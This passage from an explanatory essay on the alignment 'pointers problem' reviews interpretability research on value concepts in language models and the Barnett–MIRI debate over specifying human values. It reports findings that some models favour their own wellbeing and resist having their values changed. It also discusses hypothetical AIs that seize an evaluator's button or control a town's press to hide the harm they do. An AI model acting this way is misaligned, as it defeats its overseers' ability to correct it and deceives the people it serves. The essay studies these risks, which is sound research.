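This does not refute the reader's further argument that how people would extend their values as they learned more and thought harder may also depend on how their minds work. Data on past and present uses of the word "love" may not contain that information. This matters for pointers because an AI will meet cases that nobody has considered.

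Few people would call someone dishonest for putting down ant bait, even though it tricks ants into carrying poison home as food. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* suggested that this is because people don't regard ants as agents they communicate with. If honesty applies only between agents who deal with each other on a similar level, a superintelligent AI could understand the concept perfectly and see no reason to apply it to humans. Another commenter argued that words like "honest" imply approval, which is why people hesitate to call a wartime ambush dishonest. The boundaries of such a concept depend on what people judge to be good, so an AI must model those judgements to find them.

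This gives some support to Wentworth's later distinction. People in very different societies can share a concept of liberty and disagree about how much of it to give up for safety, and they could hardly have that argument without sharing the concept. Wentworth has said he doubts that values themselves are natural mainly because they differ so widely between cultures. The inputs to values seem more likely to be natural, though the case is stronger for health than for honesty.

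### What trained networks have in common

The theorems describe what Bob's latent must contain, but they don't guarantee that an engineer can find it. The simulation of every molecule in the forest passes the test, because its full state mediates between any two parts of the forest and "tree" is a function of that state, but the function could be hopelessly complicated. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that the embedding will be simple. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the dependence between parts, so a system with limited capacity will tend to store it as an intermediate step. Whether real networks do this is an empirical question.

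The best-known evidence comes from Huh and colleagues, who proposed in 2024 that different modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work and the finding that engineers can often merge two networks, or graft part of one onto another, and get a working network. They take these results as a sign that convergence is the usual outcome.

Such results are encouraging, but they mostly compare networks with other networks. Similar architectures and overlapping training data could explain much of the agreement, and people may not share a concept that all networks share. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rely more on texture than on shape, whereas people tend to rely on shape, possibly because they evolved seeing moving scenes rather than still photographs. Wentworth added that the design of these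 networks biases them towards repeating patterns, such as texture. Both explanations are plausible, but they imply that data and architecture can change which concepts a system learns.

A stronger test would vary the architecture and the data and look for what stays the same. In *The Plan*, Wentworth describes this as one of his two lines of research and says he understands it less well than the physical side. Ideally, he would learn how networks represent structure in general, then use that to discover which concepts are natural. The plan ends with redirecting an AI's search towards a suitable concept found inside the AI.

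In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a network uses a concept that is missing from people's list. In their example, a traveller believes that the Earth is flat and describes each position by its distances from the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But a diver descending into the ocean gets closer to both poles at once, which makes no sense to the traveller until they add the concept of depth.

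Parisini and colleagues call the missing concept frustrating, and define frustration by the signs of the relations between concepts. Suppose two known concepts are negatively related to each other, but each is positively related to a third direction in the network's activations. Multiplying the two positive signs suggests that the known concepts should go together, which contradicts the negative relation between them. Frustration measures the size of this contradiction. To compute it, they gave more weight to directions that affect the network's prediction on the task. Plain geometric angles between directions failed to detect the problem.

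In one experiment, a model learned to detect sarcasm in a set of 28,000 labelled news headlines through two concepts, positive sentiment and negative sentiment. The model lacked a third concept, the intensity of the sentiment. Intense headlines score higher on both of the others, so intensity is a source of frustration between them. In another experiment, a model had to tell photographs of gulls from photographs of terns by their white upper parts and gull-like shape, and the missing concept was a solid wing pattern. In both experiments, adding the missing concept reduced frustration between the original two and changed how the model represented them.

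The statistical evidence is thin. Each of the two comparisons rests on ten overlapping splits of one dataset and gave a p-value of 0.0488, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Results from 600 artificial datasets were much clearer. In those datasets, frustration made models that reason through human concepts less accurate and distorted the concepts, while an unrestricted model did equally well whether the hidden concept contradicted the known ones or reinforced them.

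For the pointers problem, this suggests a way to notice a failing translation. If the relations between human concepts stop making sense inside an AI's model, people may lack a variable that the AI has. But people already had the concepts of sentiment intensity and wing patterns, which the researchers had withheld. A truly new concept would have had no label ready, and the experiments involved nothing that people value for its own sake.

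## What pretrained models represent about human values

The theorems about natural latents don't show whether a particular network has a concept of anything people value. Language models are good candidates because their training text is full of people praising, blaming, wishing and complaining. Since 2025, several groups have searched inside these models for concepts such as fairness, harm and benevolence.

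### Four tests of a usable concept

A value concept inside a model is usable if it passes four tests:

- Readout: some function of the network's activations, such as a linear probe, reports the value of the concept.
- Use: changing the concept inside the network changes the network's behaviour accordingly.
- Separation: researchers can tell the concept apart from others that usually accompany it.
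- Transfer: the concept stays accurate on new kinds of cases.

A concept can pass the readout test but fail the use test. Suppose a network reads plans for the distant town and predicts whether raters will approve of them. One activation, a, records how much a plan would help the town, and another, b, records how appealing the plan sounds. The network's predicted probability of approval is sigmoid(4b). A probe could read the benefit to the town perfectly from a, but the prediction doesn't depend on a. For a plan with b = 0.5, the predicted chance of approval is 88% whether the plan would rescue the town or ruin it. The network might have computed a for an unrelated purpose, such as predicting next year's news.

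Evidence that a model uses a variable can also mislead. If a vector raised both a, the town's welfare, and b, the appeal of the prose, it would change the prediction only through b, but a researcher might attribute the change to a.

Fine-tuned models usually refuse harmful requests, so a probe for harmfulness might instead detect an upcoming refusal. Harmfulness and refusal can sometimes be separated. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that models encode harmfulness mainly at the end of the user's instruction and refusal mainly at a later position, and that the two don't always match.

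A model can represent what people value while its own choices follow some other pattern, just as a historian can know what the Spartans honoured without honouring it. Solving the pointers problem requires a representation of what people value, but many studies of "values in language models" instead measure the model's own preferences, meaning only the pattern in its choices.

### Moral concerns in people's writing

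Early work mostly examined models' answers, as the ETHICS benchmark (2021) did, or showed that probes could decode moral categories from models' activations. Newer studies also intervene on those activations.

Several studies rely on moral foundations theory, which sorts people's moral concerns into a few types, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for these five in seven base models, which have had only pretraining, and in the fine-tuned version of each. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each foundation, the researchers ran about 200 short scenarios through a model, averaged the activations and subtracted the average for a contrasting set of scenarios. They then applied the resulting vectors to Reddit posts that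 people had labelled by foundation. Because the posts weren't used to make the vectors, this tested whether the vectors transfer to new text as well as whether the foundations can be read from the activations.

In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, posts that expressed the foundation scored higher on average than the comparison posts, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a post that expresses the foundation outscores a comparison post about 55% of the time at the smallest gap and 69% at the largest, compared with 50% by chance. Each figure comes from whichever layer worked best, which probably makes it a little too high.

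So the foundations are readable on new text, but only weakly with this method. It takes one average direction and reads it only at the last token of each post, so a less crude readout might recover more.

The steering results are stronger. Adding a foundation's vector to the activations raised the model's agreement with that foundation's items on a standard moral questionnaire, and subtracting it lowered agreement. The response was close to linear in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. Steering also shifted the models' answers about political ideology in the direction moral psychologists would expect. However, the questionnaire measured the models' own answers under steering, whereas the Reddit experiment measured a representation of what people express.

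Probing results depend on the comparison set. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trains probes for six moral foundations by contrasting moral sentences with matched neutral ones. A probe trained this way could succeed by detecting that a sentence judges someone's behaviour, whether for theft or bad table manners. Yu and colleagues used breaches of social convention as a control for this reason.

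### One mechanism for many kinds of judgement

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) uses a stricter comparison to test whether models have any machinery specifically for moral judgement. It compares pairs of short phrases that differ in a word or two. In a moral pair, somebody comforts or mocks a crying child. In a prudence pair, somebody inspects or forgets the tent before a camping trip, and in an etiquette pair, a guest greets or avoids the host. Other pairs concern taste, evidence, or things nobody did, such as a good or bad harvest. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 remained after this check.

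The test covered seven base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and their fine-tuned versions. Each model had to continue a phrase ending in "is morally" or just "is". Its score was the probability it gave to 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", minus the probability it gave to 14 disapproving ones. The score is closer to a prediction of how people judge conduct than to a preference of the model, especially for a base model, which has learned only to continue text.

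The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible, which are components that bring information from earlier in the text to the current token. To test a head, they ran the phrase about mocking the child, replaced that head's output with its output from the phrase about comforting the child, and measured how much the score changed. An earlier search on separate pairs had identified ten heads in each model that seemed important for moral answers.

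Those ten heads were about as important for the other norms as for moral ones. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence, averaged 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. Without the word, their share on phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person, with no conduct to judge, was the same as on the non-moral norms. The heads seem to represent something like "good or bad, where a person is involved".

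Models depend on this broad signal. Removing the ten heads' output reduced the preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter. The effect also transferred to 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, where removing the heads eliminated 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

The narrower concept, that a matter is moral rather than one of prudence or politeness, behaves much like the activation a in the town example. It can be read from the model and has some effect, but the model's preference for the better version of a moral pair mostly doesn't depend on it. After five example sentences, models gave the highest probability to the category the raters had chosen on 81 to 92% of the prompts. But when the researchers removed the direction carrying the category from eight models, the preference fell by only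 2 to 11% in seven of them.

Liga and colleagues also found a readout that mostly detected the word "morally" rather than moral content. They searched for features, directions that a second network extracts from a model's activations, that respond to moral prompts but not to neutral ones. In one small Llama model, 91 features fitted this description, averaging an activation of 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. The moral prompts all ended in "morally", so the researchers swapped the final words. The features then averaged 0.096 on neutral prompts ending in "morally" and 0.007 on moral prompts ending in "typically".

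A concept may be readable in one part of a model and usable for steering in another. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to decode which ethical frameworks a model was drawing on at each step of its reasoning. In each of two models, the probes worked best at one layer, while steering reduced drift in the reasoning most at a different layer.

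A shared mechanism may be convenient for some purposes, since an AI with a general sense of better and worse could apply it widely. But it is a drawback for pointing to a particular value. Someone who turned up this signal to make a model more concerned about cruelty would presumably also make it more concerned about things such as hedges and table manners.

### A circle of values

Schwartz's theory of basic values, also from psychology, allows a different kind of test because it predicts how values relate to each other. It arranges them in a circle, where neighbours such as benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) tend to go together, and values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict.

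Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, divided the circle into 20 values, 18 degrees apart. If a model's vectors for these values had the same arrangement, the similarity between two vectors k steps apart would be

cos(k × 18°),

which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. To obtain the vectors, the researchers assembled about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one neutral answer, and compared the activations. The vectors therefore stand for the values that a text expresses, whoever holds them.

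In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the best method gave a rank correlation of 0.51 between the actual and predicted similarities, compared with 0.22 for the baseline of raw activations. A correlation of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the rankings, so the circle is recognisable but badly distorted. The paper's p-value of less than one in ten trillion overstates the certainty, because it matches a calculation that treats all 190 pairs of values as independent, although they come from only 20 vectors.

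One alternative explanation is that texts often express several neighbouring values at once, which would make the vectors for those values similar whatever the model had learned. The correlations fell when the researchers favoured texts with a single label, but they remained significant. The main pattern also held when the researchers paraphrased every question and answer.

The more important result came from steering the model towards one value and measuring how often it then chose answers that expressed each of the other 19. Vectors computed by comparing activations had effects that broadly followed the circle, raising compatible values and lowering opposing ones. Other methods instead adjust a vector until it produces the desired answers. These vectors raised the target value about as well, but they affected the other values unpredictably, and their correlations with the circle were between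 0.03 and 0.12.

A developer who checked only whether steering towards benevolence produced more benevolent answers couldn't tell the two kinds of vector apart. One kind seems to capture something about how benevolence relates to other values, while the other produces those answers through a shortcut, which is an example of Goodhart's law inside a network.

Larger models within a family fit better, but general ability predicted fit poorly across families. Gemma-4-31B, one of the strongest open models in the study, scored 0.38 with one of the comparison methods, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.41.

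Both this study and the one on moral foundations found value concepts in base models, so fine-tuning can't be their only source. Its effect on them is less clear. Abootorabi and colleagues found that the fit to Schwartz's circle dropped from 0.51 in Qwen3.5-9B's base version to 0.33 in its fine-tuned version, which they describe as a drift in value geometry, but they tested no other fine-tuned model. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning made all five moral foundations less readable in Qwen2.5-7B and made the Qwen models two to four times harder to steer. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, it made care much more readable and the model easier to steer. The drift may therefore depend on how each developer fine-tunes its models.

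A model can also express a value with or without being prompted to. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) computes separate directions for the two cases. Only unprompted expression could be evidence of the model's own preferences.

### The model's own preferences

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of those preferences. The researchers showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which state of the world each model would prefer. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions with the options swapped and recorded how often the models chose each outcome.

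They then fitted a utility to each of 500 outcomes. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome x is uncertain, with an average μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The preferences count as coherent if utilities fitted to some of the choices predict the rest, and if cycles are rare. A cycle occurs when a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

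By these measures, more capable models were more coherent. Preference cycles fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. More capable models' preferences between gambles also followed expected utility more closely, and linear probes predicted their utilities more accurately. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. More capable models also had utilities more like each other's, perhaps because their pretraining data overlap.

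Some of the inferred preferences were alarming. GPT-4o, a fine-tuned assistant, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were less favourable to coercive power, but also less favourable to having their values changed.

The exchange rates need some caution, because they come from fitted curves. For each good, such as lives saved in one country, the researchers fitted

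U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

where N is the quantity. If two goods have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the difference in b divided by a. Suppose a is 0.5 and the difference is 1.15. The rate is then about ten to one. If the true difference is 0.65, the rate is less than four to one. A modest error in the utilities can therefore become a large error in the price of a life, although it wouldn't usually reverse the ranking.

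A deeper objection is that forced choices can make indifference look like a preference. A model that doesn't distinguish between lives in different countries could break ties by choosing whichever country comes first in the alphabet. Its choices would never form a cycle, and a utility function would predict them almost perfectly. Showing the options in both orders removes a bias towards option "A", but not this alphabetical bias.

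Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* failed to replicate when a model could say that it was indifferent. To test how stable such measurements are, they also gave 180 survey questions to five fine-tuned assistants, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They varied only whether the answer scale ran up or down, which should not affect the answers, and whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of a step on a four-point scale.

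Those assistants date from 2024, and newer models do give coherent choices. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the elicitation with seven fine-tuned models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. They then tested whether these preferences motivated the models. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations after being told that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. The outcome was near the top of the model's own ranking in one version and near the bottom in the other. Judges compared the resulting work without knowing which version it came from.

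Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, with a 95% interval of 48.7 to 53.6%. The models had room to improve, since simply urging them to do well produced the better work 77% of the time. Promising to fund something plainly harmful made their work worse, so they didn't ignore consequences altogether. Preferred outcomes may still have had a small motivating effect, and a model might care about an outcome without believing the promise. But a model's coherent ranking of outcomes isn't enough to show that it will work harder for the ones it prefers.

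In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two fine-tuned models choose between pairs of tasks, then fitted probes to predict the utilities inferred from those choices using the models' activations. For tasks on topics absent from the training set, the predictions correlated with the actual utilities at 0.83 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.87 in Qwen-3.5-122B. Both models' probes did better than a similar probe on a separate text-encoding network, which suggests that they used information beyond the task's subject.

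In Gemma, the researchers also added the vector to the description of one task and subtracted it from the other. Depending on the sign, the model chose the first task about 1% or 99% of the time, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. Judged by readout and use, this is the most convincing evaluative concept in any of these studies. But it tracks what the model is inclined to choose rather than what people value. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored higher than benign ones on the same vector.

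Other comparisons of models' choices with their stated preferences found less consistency. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites work that found only moderate coherence in models' choices, and other work in which different models stated nearly identical values but often behaved inconsistently with them.

A model's estimates of other people's preferences can also be incoherent even when its own preferences are coherent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge how much a described person would pay for things. If the person would pay £10 for one mug and £6 for another, they should pay £4 to swap the second for the first. The models' judgements didn't fit together this way, and no single utility function could reproduce them. This is a harder standard than ranking outcomes consistently, and real people would often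 fail it too. But an AI that acts on someone's behalf has to know how strongly they want things as well as which things they prefer.

### Whose values

"Human values" in a language model might mean the values of everyone, of the people who wrote most of its training text, or of an average that nobody holds. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' answers on six dimensions of culture with survey data from different countries. The models' answers for all the countries were very close together, near the middle of almost every scale, and far from the survey results. Asking in a language that matched the country usually brought the answers closer to the survey results.

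One explanation is that the models have learned an average across cultures. Another is that they represent more of the differences than their answers show, because fine-tuning has trained them to give moderate answers. Surveys can't distinguish between these explanations because they record only the answers.

Khan and colleagues give further reasons to interpret such surveys cautiously. Whether a model seemed to resemble one country or another depended heavily on which cultural dimensions they included, so agreement on a few issues was weak evidence of agreement on the rest. Even with optimised prompts, models instructed to answer as someone from a particular country produced erratic patterns unlike those of any human population.

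Studies that examine the networks' internals avoid some of these problems but bring their own cultural assumptions. Liga and colleagues used English phrases and English-speaking raters, and Yu and colleagues tested their vectors on Reddit posts. A vector for "fairness" that matches these labels might accurately represent fairness as users of English-language forums understand it. Schwartz's circle is a better yardstick because it has support from many countries, but it describes how values relate to each other, not how much weight any particular society gives them.

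For the pointers problem, an averaged answer is worse than an uncertain one. The observer who couldn't decide between her town's welfare and its political freedom had a range of reasonable trade-offs. An AI that replaced this range with its midpoint would have settled a question she had left open.

### Which tests value concepts have passed

| Concept | Readout | Use | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
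| Moral foundations, Yu and colleagues | Yes, in base and fine-tuned models | Yes, on questionnaires | Weak, on Reddit posts |
| Good or bad for or by a person, Liga and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, on ETHICS scenarios |
| Moral as opposed to other norms, Liga and colleagues | Yes | Slight | Yes, for readout on new phrases |
| Schwartz's values, Abootorabi and colleagues | Partial fit to the circle | Yes, on multiple-choice answers | Tested only on held-out questions of the same kind |
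| The model's own task preferences, Gilg and colleagues | Yes | Almost complete control of choices in one model | Yes, on new topics |

The table supports a fairly optimistic view of what pretraining provides. Base models learn something about care, fairness and benevolence without anyone labelling these concepts, and researchers can use the representations they find to change the models' behaviour. This agrees with Wentworth's guess that the inputs to human values are easier for a network to learn than the values themselves.

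This evidence is much weaker support for the claim that a model contains a concept precise enough to use as a powerful AI's goal. The signal that most influences moral verdicts is broader than morality, and the narrower category of the moral has little influence. Well-being is an especially awkward case, because the signal in the attention heads responds when something good or bad happens to a person, as a concept of well-being should, but responds about equally when somebody is rude to a host.

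The transfer tests are also fairly easy. A Reddit post differs from a psychologist's scenario, but both describe situations that people already know how to judge. None of the experiments in the table uses cases where the outcome that is good for people differs from the one they would approve of, as it did when the AI controlled the town's press. A concept of what people value and a concept of what they approve of would give different answers in such cases, but the same answer on nearly all the text in these experiments.

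## Whether understanding human values makes them easy to specify

Researchers can look for value concepts inside a language model, but they can also ask it questions. If someone describes the two policies for the distant town to a recent chatbot, it will almost certainly answer that aid is better than press control and give sensible reasons. Perhaps designers don't need to define what people value, because they can refer to the model's answers.

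Matthew Barnett made an argument of this kind in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. He addressed it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had worked on alignment long before chatbots could discuss ethics. All three replied, and much of the exchange was about what each side had claimed.

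### Understanding, specifying and caring

Barnett's argument involves understanding, specifying and caring about human values, which are different things. An AI understands human values if it has an accurate model of them, even if it lies about them or says nothing. Specifying human values, in Barnett's sense, means having an explicit function that people can query to find out how good an outcome is. An AI cares about human values if they determine what it tries to bring about.

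A con artist understands what his victims value, but they can't rely on him to tell them and he doesn't act on it. An honest adviser with no power can tell people which outcomes are good without bringing any of them about. Barnett's claim is that GPT-4 comes close to being such an adviser. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. MIRI presented two tasks as hard: specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an average person, and getting an AI to care about maximising it.
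2. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions, in a form that people can read, and it generally does what its users mean.
3. A model that people can query like this is close to being the function in the first task.
4. The first task is therefore easier than MIRI suggested, and MIRI should be more optimistic about alignment.

His evidence for the first premise comes from MIRI's own writing. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), someone who wants their mother to be safe wishes for her to be further from the centre of a building. Throwing her out of the building would grant the wish. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares compared AI to Mickey Mouse's magic broom, which obeys an order to fill a cauldron and floods the room. He treated choosing the right objective and making the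 AI pursue it as separate tasks, both important.

Barnett doesn't claim that MIRI expected AIs to misunderstand human values, that those values are simple, that GPT-4 cares about them, or that anyone has completely solved the specification problem. He added his clearest explanation of the difference between understanding and specifying values only after the three had replied, but the version they read already said that people could query the model and see its judgements.

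### The replies from MIRI

In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said the complexity of wishes matters because designers have to get that complexity into an AI's preferences. In his view, they have no reliable way to put anything there, and a complicated target makes an unreliable method more dangerous. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of the machine but aren't what makes it hard to build.

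A commenter on MIRI's side argued that preferences are harder to instil than beliefs. An AI that reasons badly about human psychology will probably reason badly about astrophysics too, so its errors tend to show up and training can correct them, but an AI with bad values may still reason well about astrophysics. Another commenter replied that training can penalise bad behaviour just as it penalises false predictions.

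Barnett objected that he had never accused MIRI of expecting a superintelligence to misunderstand people. A reader then restated Barnett's view to address Yudkowsky's argument directly, suggesting that human values may be complex, but a short piece of code can now refer to them with the instruction "call GPT and ask it what's good". Barnett accepted this as a reasonably accurate summary.

Bensinger answered that an instruction to dial a random number and ask whoever picks up is just as short. He said GPT-4 would justify much more optimism only if somebody showed how to use it to solve a part of alignment that a phone call couldn't. Another reader thought the comparison was unfair because a stranger on the phone doesn't know the AI's situation and thinks too slowly to check every decision. A language model built into the AI could share the AI's knowledge and keep up with it.

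That is a good answer to the practical objection, but it assumes that the language model can read the AI's world model, whereas GPT-4 judges descriptions in English. Suppose an AI plans to control the town's newspapers. "Every report from the town will be good" and "the town will be no better off, but nobody outside will know" are both true descriptions of the result, and a sensible judge would rate the first much higher. To get the right verdict, the description has to include how the town is faring, which requires finding the variable for the town's welfare in the AI's model. Wentworth's problem is about this translation from the AI's model into English, which has to happen before Barnett's function can be applied.

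MIRI's own account of the task was more demanding than judging situations already put into words. Barnett quotes an Arbital page that describes the ideal as a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns how good that universe is. Such a function would have to recognise a thriving town from the particles alone, whereas a chatbot is told that it is a town.

Yudkowsky raised a related difficulty in a 2024 exchange with Barnett. He granted that a perfect evaluator might simplify some approaches to alignment, but said it has to be something physical, such as a person pressing a button. An AI might then learn to drug the person or seize the button. Dewey's remedy for the easy version of wireheading would remove the incentive to tamper, but the evaluator would then have to score states of the AI's world model, which would again require a translation. Barnett was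 more optimistic about supervision, arguing that judging a plan is usually easier than producing one and that people can use other software to help them judge.

The historical evidence supports a modest version of Barnett's first premise. Bensinger described choosing the right goal as a "smaller but nontrivial additional step" after the main problem of aiming a superintelligence at any goal, so MIRI did regard specification as a separate difficulty, though never as most of the problem. He also admitted that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good with language so early. But Soares could point to the abstract of his paper on value learning, which warned that a machine might understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them.

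### Good answers and safe goals

Soares objected to the third premise, the step from good answers to an adequate function. He argued that the hard part of specifying values is to single out something that stays good when a powerful AI optimises for it. In his view, it is not enough for a system to answer dilemmas as well as a person does, such as whom to call when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre.

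The two standards can be far apart. Suppose a model correctly labels 99% of excellent plans as excellent, but also gives that label to one bad plan in a thousand. On a test with equal numbers of each, it would be right more than 99% of the time. If an AI uses the model to search through a million plans, of which 100 are excellent and the rest bad, the model will pass 99 excellent plans and about 1,000 bad ones. Only 9% of the plans that pass will be excellent. An AI that searched specifically for high scores might do even worse, because it would tend to find the kinds of plan the model misjudges.

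Barnett had anticipated this objection and considered the standard unreasonable. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* refers to the judgements "you would make", which suggests that the original target was an ordinary person's judgement. Barnett asked Soares whether ordinary people can single out what is worth optimising for. If they can, he expected that models would soon be able to as well. If they can't, he wanted to know who could.

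Soares answered that people can't specify human values directly, but sufficiently careful people can do it through what he called indirection. They can refer to a process for working out what a good future would be, such as careful reflection by humanity, instead of describing that future themselves. He thought specification was not especially hard if indirection works. But he warned against pointing a superintelligence at a language model's imitation of that process, because small errors in the imitation could add up. If the imitation got each step of an argument right 99% of the time, and nothing corrected its mistakes, it would get 100 steps in a row right only about 37% of the time.

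Soares and Barnett agree that designers can refer to values without writing them out, but disagree about what designers should refer to and how accurate the reference has to be. *But exactly how complex and fragile* gives some support to Barnett on accuracy. It compares the omissions in the usual cautionary tales, such as forgetting to say that consciousness is good, to leaving the nostrils out of a written description of a face. A system that learns from examples is unlikely to make that sort of mistake. Its remaining errors may be much less harmful than those of a hand-written goal, though this doesn't tell us whether that would still be true when the system searches through a million plans.

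Another objection in the thread is that understanding makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones. Suppose an AI with a poor world model needs 1,000 bits to define "what people value" and 990 to define "what people approve of". A better world model might reduce these to 30 and 20. If each extra bit halves the chance that training settles on a goal, the wrong goal is 1,024 times as likely as the right one in both cases. These numbers are invented, and the real gap might narrow or reverse, but a shorter definition of the right goal helps only if the definitions of wrong goals don't shrink by as many bits.

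### Four meanings of "human values"

Lauro Langosco, another researcher, thought that specification was still hard and unsolved and that Barnett was using the term differently from other people. Much the same is true of "human values". One reader of the exchange noticed that Barnett and most commenters meant what people report when someone asks about their values, while MIRI meant what people would conclude after a long process of reflection. GPT-4 could supply the first about as well as a random person. The second, this reader thought, would take moral reasoning as difficult as original scientific research. (He also doubted that it was a coherent idea.)

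At least four things could be meant:

- What people say: the values they report in conversations, surveys and books.
- What people approve of: the outcomes or actions they endorse when they see or read about them.
- What people would endorse after reflection: the judgements they would reach with more knowledge, time and clarity.
- What is good: whatever is in fact worth wanting, even if people would never come to want it.

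Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the best-known version of the third. He suggested in 2004 that a superintelligent AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. In his proposal, the AI should act on these wishes where they agree and hold back where they diverge. Arbital describes CEV as a goal for an AI that acts entirely on its own authority, and advises against attempting it first.

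Current training methods mostly use the first two meanings. According to a brief by IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, these methods treat people's preferences about a model's behaviour as a condensed form of broader values. For example, fairness may become a preference that the model avoid offensive stereotypes. A bank's model could satisfy that preference and still reject loan applications unfairly.

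Stephen McAleese, a commenter on Barnett's post, pointed out that developers build the reward model, the network that scores answers during fine-tuning, from a pretrained language model. The reward model therefore starts with everything the language model has learned. This is the clearest case of turning understanding into an explicit function, but developers then train the reward model on people's ratings, so it learns to predict approval.

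The four meanings lead to different answers when a society's views change. In 1800, children as young as six or seven worked long days in British cotton mills, and many respectable people thought the work was good for them. Suppose an AI in that year had to decide whether to build more of these mills.

| "Human values" means | Probable verdict on child labour in 1800 | What the verdict depends on |
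|---|---|---|
| What people say | Acceptable | Whom the AI asks |
| What people approve of | Acceptable after a tour of a tidy mill, perhaps not after an accident | What the AI shows them |
| What they would endorse after reflection | Probably unacceptable | How the AI models reflection |
| What is good | Unacceptable, if the modern view is correct | Whether there are moral facts apart from human judgement |

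What people would conclude on reflection is less certain than it seems. A mill worker's parents might learn how many children the machines injured and conclude that the work was wrong. They might also learn what would happen to their family without the wages and conclude that the work was a terrible necessity. Their final view could depend on which they considered first. The condition "if they knew more" doesn't specify the order, and "if they were more like the people they wish they were" assumes that their wishes about themselves were good.

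A language model might fill these gaps with its own understanding of the words. One commenter on Barnett's post objected that people use words like "smarter" inconsistently and have hardly ever applied them to the cases that matter for CEV, such as a person with far greater mental abilities than anyone has had. Designers would be hoping that the model extends the word as they would want, but, as with the chimpanzees, the old concept may not determine the answer in the new case.

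The fourth meaning, "what is good", is different because studying people could not guarantee the right answer. If there are moral facts that people could miss even after ideal reflection, an AI that carried out CEV perfectly might still do wrong. If there are none, "what is good" may mean roughly what people would endorse after reflection, or it may refer to nothing. Philosophers disagree about this, so a specification of human values that depends on the answer is open to the same dispute.

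A modern chatbot condemns child labour in cotton mills, but this doesn't show which of the four meanings it has learned, because for most people today all four lead to the same verdict. They lead to different verdicts only on practices that people still accept but would reject on reflection, and nobody has a list of correct verdicts for those.

Barnett replied that the first generation of powerful AI doesn't need CEV. He quoted Yudkowsky as saying that he doesn't have ideal goals in mind when he calls alignment difficult, because even preventing an AI from killing everyone would be hard. Barnett thinks an ordinary person's judgement is enough for that. This is plausible for the worst outcomes, since people in 1800 and people now would both reject human extinction. It is much less plausible for an AI that decides how a society should develop. Guided by the ordinary judgement of 1800, such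 an AI might have pursued that era's priorities, such as building cotton mills.

### Doing what the user intends

A year after his post, Barnett wrote that his language had been careless and that focusing on MIRI's framing had been a mistake. Restating his main idea in terms of instructions, he argued that people working on AI safety around 2015 commonly imagined an AI that would follow a flawed goal to the letter, with disastrous results, whereas language models generally do what the person asking for help meant.

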